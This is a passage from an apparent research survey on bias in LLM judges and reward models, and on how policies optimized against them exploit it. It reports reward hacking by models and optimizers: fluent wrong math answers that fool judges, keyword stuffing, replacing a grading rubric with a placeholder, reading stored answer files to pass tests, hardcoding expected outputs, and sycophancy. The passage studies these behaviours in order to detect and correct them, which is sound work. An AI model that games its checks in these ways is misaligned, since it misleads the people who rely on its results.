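The improvement on MT-Bench didn't come from removing style bias. Under the combined strategy, style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the five judges also became more favorable to longer answers. Perhaps the rubric's criteria of completeness and depth of reasoning led them to reward the appearance of both. With either prompt, every judge preferred a full answer to a truncated one in at least 88% of cases, so they could all recognize real completeness.

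Step-by-step reasoning without a swap or rubric reduced style bias more, to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik recommends converting answers to a common format before judging. This prevents the judge from favoring markdown, but it also removes any real benefit the formatting had for readers.

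## Why training against a symmetrized judge targets the remaining bias

When a judge grades a finished model, the bias left after symmetrization can distort the result only through answers the model already gives. Training on the judge's verdicts makes the answers the judge overrates more common, so even a small bias can eventually determine how the model answers nearly every time.

### The reward and the penalty for drifting

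Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they started from. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the answer $y$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the policy's probability, and $r(x,y)$ the judge's score. The training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

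The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy matches the starting model and grows as they become more different. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the position effect it stood for in earlier formulas.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy in a few steps. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

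$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ and rescaling gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this is the only optimum when $\beta$ is above zero. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, a very strong penalty keeps the policy at the starting model, and a very weak one leaves only the highest-scoring answers that the starting model can produce. The formula is older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

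Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model can answer in two styles that are equally good and equally common at the start, and the judge's residual bias gives one of them 0.3 more reward. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the odds in favor of that style become $e^{0.3/0.05} = e^6$, or about 403 to 1. The table shows how common the favored style becomes at different penalties. The last column assumes that the favored style's answers are worse by 0.2, which reduces its net advantage to 0.1.

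| $\beta$ | Share of favored style, equal quality | Share of favored style, worse by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 88% |

The penalty has little effect here because the policy only has to switch to a style that was already common. Giving up one of two equally common styles adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty grows by at most 0.035, while the switch raises the average reward by about 0.15.

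These numbers apply to the end point of unlimited training. Real training stops earlier, and many developers divide the rewards by their spread, which changes the effective $\beta$. So the formula is a better guide to the direction a policy moves than to how far it moves.

### What symmetrization takes out of the reward

If the symmetrized score is quality plus an average error, $\bar r = q + \bar e$, the odds become

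$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(q_a - q_b)/\beta}\; e^{(\bar e_a - \bar e_b)/\beta}$$

A bias that cancels does not appear in $\bar e$, so the policy gets no extra reward for exploiting it. The residual bias still has its full effect in the last factor.

Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to an answer's score for headings and 0.2 for a confident tone, and the developer strips all headings before judging. Headings no longer raise the score, but with $\beta = 0.05$ training still multiplies the odds of a confident tone by $e^4$, or about 55. If the starting model uses headings and a confident tone independently, this factor is the same as before the correction.

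If the policy's answer always comes second, using an order swap to remove a constant position effect doesn't change the optimal policy. The effect adds the same number of logits to every answer to a prompt, and with logits as rewards, that amount cancels in $Z$. If the order is random, swapping removes the noise that the order adds to each reward. This helps the policy learn from fewer comparisons what the judge rewards, whether that is quality or a confident tone.

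The policy can exploit a position effect that depends on the answer, even without controlling the order. In the earlier example, where the judge gives long answers a larger first-position bonus, long answers keep an advantage of 0.5 after swapping. At $\beta = 0.05$, that advantage multiplies their odds by about 22,000.

### Ties can reward confusing the judge

The rule for combining the two orders can reward a policy for making the verdict depend on order. Suppose a policy competes against a fixed baseline, and the evaluator counts a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, worth half a win. If the policy's answers win 30% of comparisons in both orders and lose the rest in both orders, it scores 30%. If its answers instead make the verdict depend only on the order, every comparison is a tie and it scores 50%.

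A policy that does this only where it would otherwise lose scores 65%, with 30% from wins and 35% from ties. If the evaluator drops disagreements instead, the same policy wins every remaining comparison. These figures are calculated from the scoring rules, not measured in a training run.

A policy could plausibly find such answers, because judges reverse their verdicts most often on pairs they can't tell apart. The policy might copy the baseline's structure and phrasing without its substance, or make its own mistakes hard to check.

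Averaging the judge's logits over both orders removes the policy's reward for making the order matter. Suppose that without position bias, the judge would favor the policy's answer with 30% probability, a logit of −0.85. The table shows the policy's expected score as the position effect grows.

| Rule | No effect | Effect of 1.5 | Effect of 3 | Effect of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the logits, then convert to a probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
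| Average the two probabilities | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Take the likelier verdict in each order, tie if they disagree | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging probabilities still rewards a policy for making the verdict on a losing comparison depend on answer order, though more gradually than the tie rule does. Counting every disagreement between the two orders as a loss for the policy would remove this incentive, but it would penalize answers that are as good as the baseline's.

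Even with averaged logits, a policy can raise its score by making the content of its answers harder to judge. If the judge can't detect the error in a bad answer, the logit moves from −0.85 toward zero and the score rises toward 50%.

### How a correction can move the bias

In the example with headings and tone, removing one bias left the effect of the other unchanged because the two features were independent. In real answers, features are often correlated. Careful answers tend to be longer, for instance, because hedging takes words.

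Suppose a model initially gives long, hedged answers and short, confident ones equally often. The judge adds 0.3 for length and 0.2 for confidence, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Without correction, the long answers have a net advantage of 0.1, and only 12% of answers are confident after training. If the developer removes the length bonus, the short answers have an advantage of 0.2, and 98% of answers are confident after training. The correction worked as intended, but the policy now exploits the judge's preference for confidence.

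In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues name and analyze this effect. They start with a learned reward $\tilde R$ and a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and confidence. On a fixed set of test cases, the audit distribution, they find the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward. The weight $g_i$ measures how much the reward relies on feature $i$. The standard correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

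$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i \phi_i$$

On the audit distribution, this sets the weight of feature $i$ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. But the policy's answers after optimization come from a different distribution, the policy-induced distribution, where the features may be related differently, so the change may affect other biases too.

The researchers classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

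| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which test cases the developer used to estimate $g_i$, a problem called audit-distribution sensitivity. A correction fitted to human verdicts might succeed where one fitted to an LLM judge's verdicts fails.

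The classification counts a change in either direction as contamination, which is stricter than necessary. If a length correction also made answers less overconfident, the result would count as contaminated, even though most developers would be pleased.

Some evidence also links length to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favor endorsement. However, the one-word verdicts that the models gave when asked separately had no reliable relation to response length.

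### Why a fixed test set can't identify the outcome

The main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated one, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, accuracy at matched style and any combination of these, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer.

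The proof uses a reward that is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters. The features are uncorrelated in the audit distribution, and the correction removes length from the reward. The starting models differ only in how length is related to the other two features. If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, removing length changes the policy's average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and its average accuracy by $-\rho_{LA}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LA}$ are length's correlations with confidence and accuracy in the starting model.

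The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$. It follows the proof, except that the nonzero correlations between length and confidence are negative here, so confidence rises rather than falls.

| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
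| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same reward, correction and test cases, and the test cases contain no information about the starting model, so every score on those cases is the same in all four rows.

This also suggests a way around the theorem. If the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, the evaluator can weight each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates optimized policies this way, using 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

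Reweighting fails when the policy moves to answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses a trick that raises the reward by 0.6. A sample of 1,000 answers would not include the trick about 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the trick would appear in 94% of the optimal policy's answers.

The theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail, so they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of ten reward models in which accuracy on fixed pairs predicted optimization results moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75.

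Scores based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards, so two judges that rank all answers identically can train different policies. Halving all rewards leaves every ranking the same but has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. In the example of the two equally good styles, it would lower the odds from 403 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Corrections usually change the spread of the rewards, and so does averaging a judge's probabilities over two orders.

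A second theorem is that measurements on the policy-induced distributions are enough to identify the outcome. The evaluator needs the changes in true quality and in each spurious feature between the two policies. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. In practice, the evaluator has to measure true quality and know which features are spurious.

### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

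To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the earlier test of verbose math answers, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps.

They then tested the policies on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated the probability that it was correct.

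| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty hardly changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

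The researchers call this a harmful substitution of confidence for length. They cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence, and can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. A length penalty discourages the words that express doubt. They also cite an audit showing that the same reward model rewards fabricated quotations and invented details, so a policy has other biases to exploit.

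The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, which doesn't obviously explain the loss of accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward relied more on confidence in the trained policy's answers, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions. The four runs with the largest penalty probably differed a lot from one another, since the 95% interval for their TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52.

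Sycophancy didn't change significantly, even though it was linked to length in the Reddit data. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of damage but not how often it does.

### Re-testing two length corrections

The researchers also tested two published corrections with best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each prompt. One correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction. The other fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length over all answers and subtracts it from the reward.

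On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. The two can have opposite signs, as in this small example:

| Prompt | Words | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2 | 1.8 |
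| First | 200 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 300 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Second | 400 | 2 | 1.2 |

Across all four answers, scores rise by 0.002 points per word. Subtracting that slope reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. But for each prompt, the shorter answer already scored 1 point higher, and the correction widens that gap to 1.2 points.

The real reward models showed a similar pattern. The next table shows the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The last two columns show how often, in length-controlled comparisons, the answer picked after the correction beat the one picked before it.

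| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | After curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

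After the curve correction, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and two of the five picked slightly worse answers than before. On grade-school math problems, all five favored longer answers after the same correction, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing the length direction worked better for four reward models but clearly hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though that model's correlation with length moved closer to zero. A smaller measured bias, even among answers to the same prompt, therefore doesn't guarantee better choices.

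The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely neutral, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the one that did better, and the team didn't tune the curve for each reward model. Most of the differences in win rate are also small. Nobody measured other features of the selected answers, so the failures could come from overcorrection rather than substitution.

### Measuring what the policy does

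Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. By their criteria, none had enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests above. Twelve others reported better answers after optimization but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

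Some of the 25 works without evidence of failure probably describe successful corrections, and a developer may accept a contaminated success if the answers improved. It is more worrying that none of the works measured confidence in the policy's answers, since a length correction is likely to affect it.

The researchers recommend the following checks:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and compare the answers with those from the uncorrected reward.
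- Measure correctness with a method that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, since rankings don't reveal a change of scale.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models of different origin, and fit the correction to more than one set of test cases.
- If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction. If a partial correction helps, the full one was too strong. If none helps, the correction may be removing something that readers value.

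Tracking more features makes the test more informative, but the list may still be incomplete. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy might not notice that the policy has started inventing quotations. Averages can also hide changes. If half the answers become 100 words longer and the other half 100 words shorter, the average length stays the same.

### From length penalties to order swaps

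Applying the results of Lamparth and colleagues to a symmetrized judge is an inference. Their theorems concern corrections to a scalar reward, a single number for each answer. A symmetrized judge can supply such a number, for instance the averaged logit against a fixed baseline. But an order swap isn't a correction as they define it, because position is not a feature of the answer. Their experiments also didn't include swaps.

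The claim that pressure moves from one feature to another applies poorly to a constant position effect. The policy couldn't exploit that effect, so cancelling it doesn't push the policy toward anything else. The claim is more plausible for methods that remove something the policy controls, such as converting all answers to plain text or rewriting them in a common style.

The argument about fixed test sets carries over more easily. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on every test pair and favors confident answers by 0.3, but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Two starting models each give confident answers half the time. In the first, 80% of confident answers and 40% of hedged ones are correct. In the second, the percentages are reversed. Both start at 60% accuracy. With $\beta = 0.05$, training makes nearly all answers confident, so the first model's accuracy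 rises to about 80% and the second's falls to about 40%. The judge is perfectly consistent on the test pairs in both cases.

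## Experiments with policies optimized against imperfect judges

Besides the experiments by Lamparth and colleagues, three studies optimize a policy against a corrected judge, and all three correct for length. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the correction. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained on corrected and ordinary reward models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a length-corrected reward model among several defenses.

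*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) show what an optimizer does with a judge's errors. Both use plain judges, so neither tests symmetrization.

### Rewards averaged over both orders

Developers have used order swaps in training since at least 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes creating training labels by having a language model judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards during reinforcement learning. With eight answers to a prompt, judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the other seven, also in both orders, takes 14.

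*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order instead. It also shows that changing the order moved one 7-billion-parameter judge's score on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points.

A search of preprints turned up no training run that compares single-order with both-order rewards. The closest experiments measure the judge, not a policy trained against it. For instance, the permutation-aware training by Zheng and colleagues changes the judge. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model that at first favored the second answer moved toward an even split during its own training, even without a weighting against position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* recommends assessing how order noise affects model training, which suggests its authors didn't know of such a test either.

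Both-order rewards are expected to speed up learning, so a fair test would give policies trained with and without them the same number of judge calls and measure their answers with something other than the judge.

### Small policies and judges without an answer key

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A frozen judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" when asked whether the final answer was right. Each judge scored one solution at a time, so there was no order to swap.

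The study paired the two policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. It trained each policy with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A solution counted as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of correct solutions passed at the start of training.

Acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on those problems never rose by more than 4 points when averaged over repeated runs, although it rose by 8.5 points in one run. The table shows seven of the combinations. Its last two columns give the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted.

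| Judge | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% | 30% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 21% | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 45% | 99% |
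| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 43% | 99% |

In the last row, the policy gets almost every problem wrong and the judge accepts almost everything it writes.

To test whether these policies could have learned much from any reward in so few steps, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so its lack of progress in the other runs was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Its flat accuracy in other runs therefore can't be attributed to the judge, but the collapses can, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when the reward was based on correct answers.

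Better judges were fooled less. Wang measured a judge's skill by the chance that it initially scored a right answer above a wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, this had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the eventual rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Size helped within each model family but was a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

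One of two comparisons that Wang chose in advance is evidence against the competing view that the outcome depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. The Qwen 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but the 0.5B policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison pointed the same way, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

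### Fluent mistakes

Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge gave the solution a score of 0.82.

Of 220 accepted answers that Wang classified, 127 had a wrong plan, such as a missing step, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones (with the 3B judge, an average of 124 tokens against 146), so the policies hadn't learned to get wrong answers accepted by making them longer.

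Reordering would not expose these mistakes, because the judge would probably overlook them in either position. Paraphrasing the question might help if the judge notices the mistake under some wordings, but nobody tested that here.

This small experiment covers one task and one prompt, with two to four runs per combination, and the judges answered in a single word without reasoning first. A current frontier model would catch a wrong sum of three numbers, so the result is more relevant to tasks that are hard for judges of any size to check.

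### Which error a policy finds first

A judge usually has several weaknesses, and its error rates alone don't show which one a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts this from each pattern's exposure, a measure taken before training that combines how often the policy produces the pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited a loophole, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone predicted the right pattern in only 6 of them.

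When the researchers masked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the policy still exploited the same loophole. Masking the pattern with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and moved it to another pattern. This shift resembles reward bias substitution, and the result gives developers an easy way to guess which pattern the policy will exploit next. The prediction covers only the first loophole, however, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over later if the policy keeps producing it.

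### Too little and too much length correction

Some reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a second model that predicts whether an unfinished answer will be correct. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues froze such a critic and used its prediction as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics.

The critic was good at recognizing correct answers but biased against long ones. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, its score correlated with length at −0.43. An early policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

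The researchers then estimated the bias from responses with known outcomes. They measured how the score changed with length among correct responses, did the same among incorrect ones, and averaged the two curves. This leaves in place the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often, which they couldn't have separated from the bias using verdicts alone.

Four runs applied this correction at different strengths. The table gives strength as the typical spread of the correction among answers to one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The 56% run used the whole estimated curve. The last two columns give accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

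| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in response length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

A policy can exploit a correction that is too weak or too strong. Suppose a judge deducts 0.10 points for every extra 1,000 tokens. If the correction adds back 0.06, shorter answers still score higher, and if it adds back 0.13, longer answers do. The remaining bias is smaller than the original in both cases, but training keeps pushing the policy in the direction it favors.

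Even a well-chosen curve couldn't remove the slope everywhere, because the critic's bias differed between correct and incorrect answers. After one version of the correction, score still correlated with length, at −0.26 for correct answers and +0.22 for incorrect ones, so a policy could raise its reward by padding incorrect answers. As responses grew, more of them hit the 5,120-token limit, and the critic had to judge unfinished text unlike the text used to fit the curve. By the end of the 56% run, 97% of responses hit the limit.

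That run also reached the highest accuracy in the study before it collapsed, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on correct answers. So the reward contained useful information that the policy later stopped using. Each setup was run only once, and the runs had different lengths, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its size.

### What a threshold changed

To remedy this, Li and colleagues turned the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward. An answer gets 1 if its score is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so changing the length of an answer that already passes can't raise its reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value, even though the correction was stronger than in any of the four runs above.

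One of these policies averaged 41.1% over four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on correct answers and 40.0% for the starting model. But the threshold lowered the best AIME scores, which averaged 25.7% instead of 29.2%.

The cutoff didn't work without the length correction. With the cutoff alone, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points, presumably because shortening an answer could still raise its score above the cutoff. Using both didn't stop all exploitation either. At first, the share of answers rewarded was at most 1 point above the share that were correct, but after 300 steps the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points because the policy gradually produced more wrong answers that passed.

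### Policies trained on corrected reward models

Another approach is to correct the reward model during training. In their reward-model study, Li and colleagues train a small network to predict from the reward model's internal activations which of two answers is longer, and they penalize activations that make this prediction possible.

The correction reduced the correlation between reward and length only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468 on a standard test set, but the policies improved more than this change suggests. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% accuracy over nine benchmarks after training with the corrected reward model, compared with 63.3% after training with an ordinary reward model and 62.8% before training. Average response length fell from 754 to 679 tokens.

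However, most of the gain over the starting model comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was only 0.9 points. Results were more even with a second starting model, which scored 59.3% with the corrected reward model and 56.9% with an ordinary one.

A plain penalty of 0.001 points per token did worse than either. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average to 61.4% and cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 76.0%. This isn't surprising, since step-by-step solutions need tokens.

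### Optimizing prompts instead of weights

An optimizer can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi describes several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps the version with the better score. The tasks were contract analysis, compliance review and rating the quality of code.

In one case, the judge checked whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer found that the judge favored certain keywords and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

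Other failures involved the software around the judge. The optimizer was supposed to improve a judge's instructions for rating code, but it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because human ratings tended to be near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder.

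One engineer reported these results from practice, without controlled comparisons, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. The keyword case is still a clear example of an optimizer finding a judge's style bias without any training.

### Stronger judges and trusted answers

Using a better judge helped in Wang's experiment, but even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Wang also cites a study in which more accurate models for checking mathematics remained exploitable, especially after fine-tuning, and another in which reasoning judges led policies to produce adversarial outputs.

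In Wahi's experiment, four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions with stricter definitions and rules for rating code never raised exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3%. Asking the judge to explain before scoring raised it to 51.9%, or three more matches among the 54 code repositories. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of those repositories.

Trusted labels are more valuable, even when they cover only some of the answers. Li and colleagues replaced the critic's verdict with the correct one for a random half of the answers. After 300 steps, rewards exceeded true accuracy by only 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on the half that the critic still scored, compared with about 5 points without labels. Average accuracy was about the same, at 41.3%, so over this period the labels mainly kept the reward closer to true accuracy.

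Wahi set aside cases that the optimizer never saw. In the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which is some evidence of real improvement. Wahi also recommends including a few cases that no honest agent can pass. One such case, included by accident, revealed that agents with a perfect score had been reading the answers from stored files. Without access to the files, they passed 68.1% of cases.

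Trusted labels have to be correct. In one case, a data-import error marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. Because of this label, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse.

### Auditing during training

Beigi and colleagues train an "auditor" model to detect exploitation of the reward model as it happens. They first train a "hacker" model to get high scores from a frozen reward model by any means, while the auditor learns to recognize the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then train the actual policy and reduce the reward for any answer that the auditor flags as suspicious.

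They tested this on three kinds of exploitation. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Sycophancy" is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and "gamed code" is how often it cheated on programming tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Gamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
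| No defense | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Penalty for drifting | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model that separates length from quality | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor did best in all three tests and preserved nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Averaging several reward models helped much less, as expected if the models share biases. The length-corrected reward model removed about three quarters of the extra length.

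An auditor can miss tricks it wasn't trained on. It detected gamed code barely better than chance when trained only on sycophancy (0.58) or only on length (0.55), where chance is 0.5. Even when the auditor had the right training, the policy cheated on 18.4% of programming tasks. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, so it won't work with a commercial judge that returns only text.

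### Early stopping and separate judges

If a policy improves before it starts exploiting the judge, a developer can stop training at the peak. In the 56% run of the critic study, this would have kept 29.2% accuracy instead of 16.2%. In Wang's experiment, stopping early would have prevented the collapses but gained almost nothing, because the policies had learned so little.

It also requires a signal other than the reward, because the reward keeps rising. Accuracy on the training problems can mislead too. With Wang's 7B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on sampled training answers rose from 23% to 47%, but its most probable answers to held-out problems were no more accurate than before. Training had mostly made the policy produce its already most probable answers more often.

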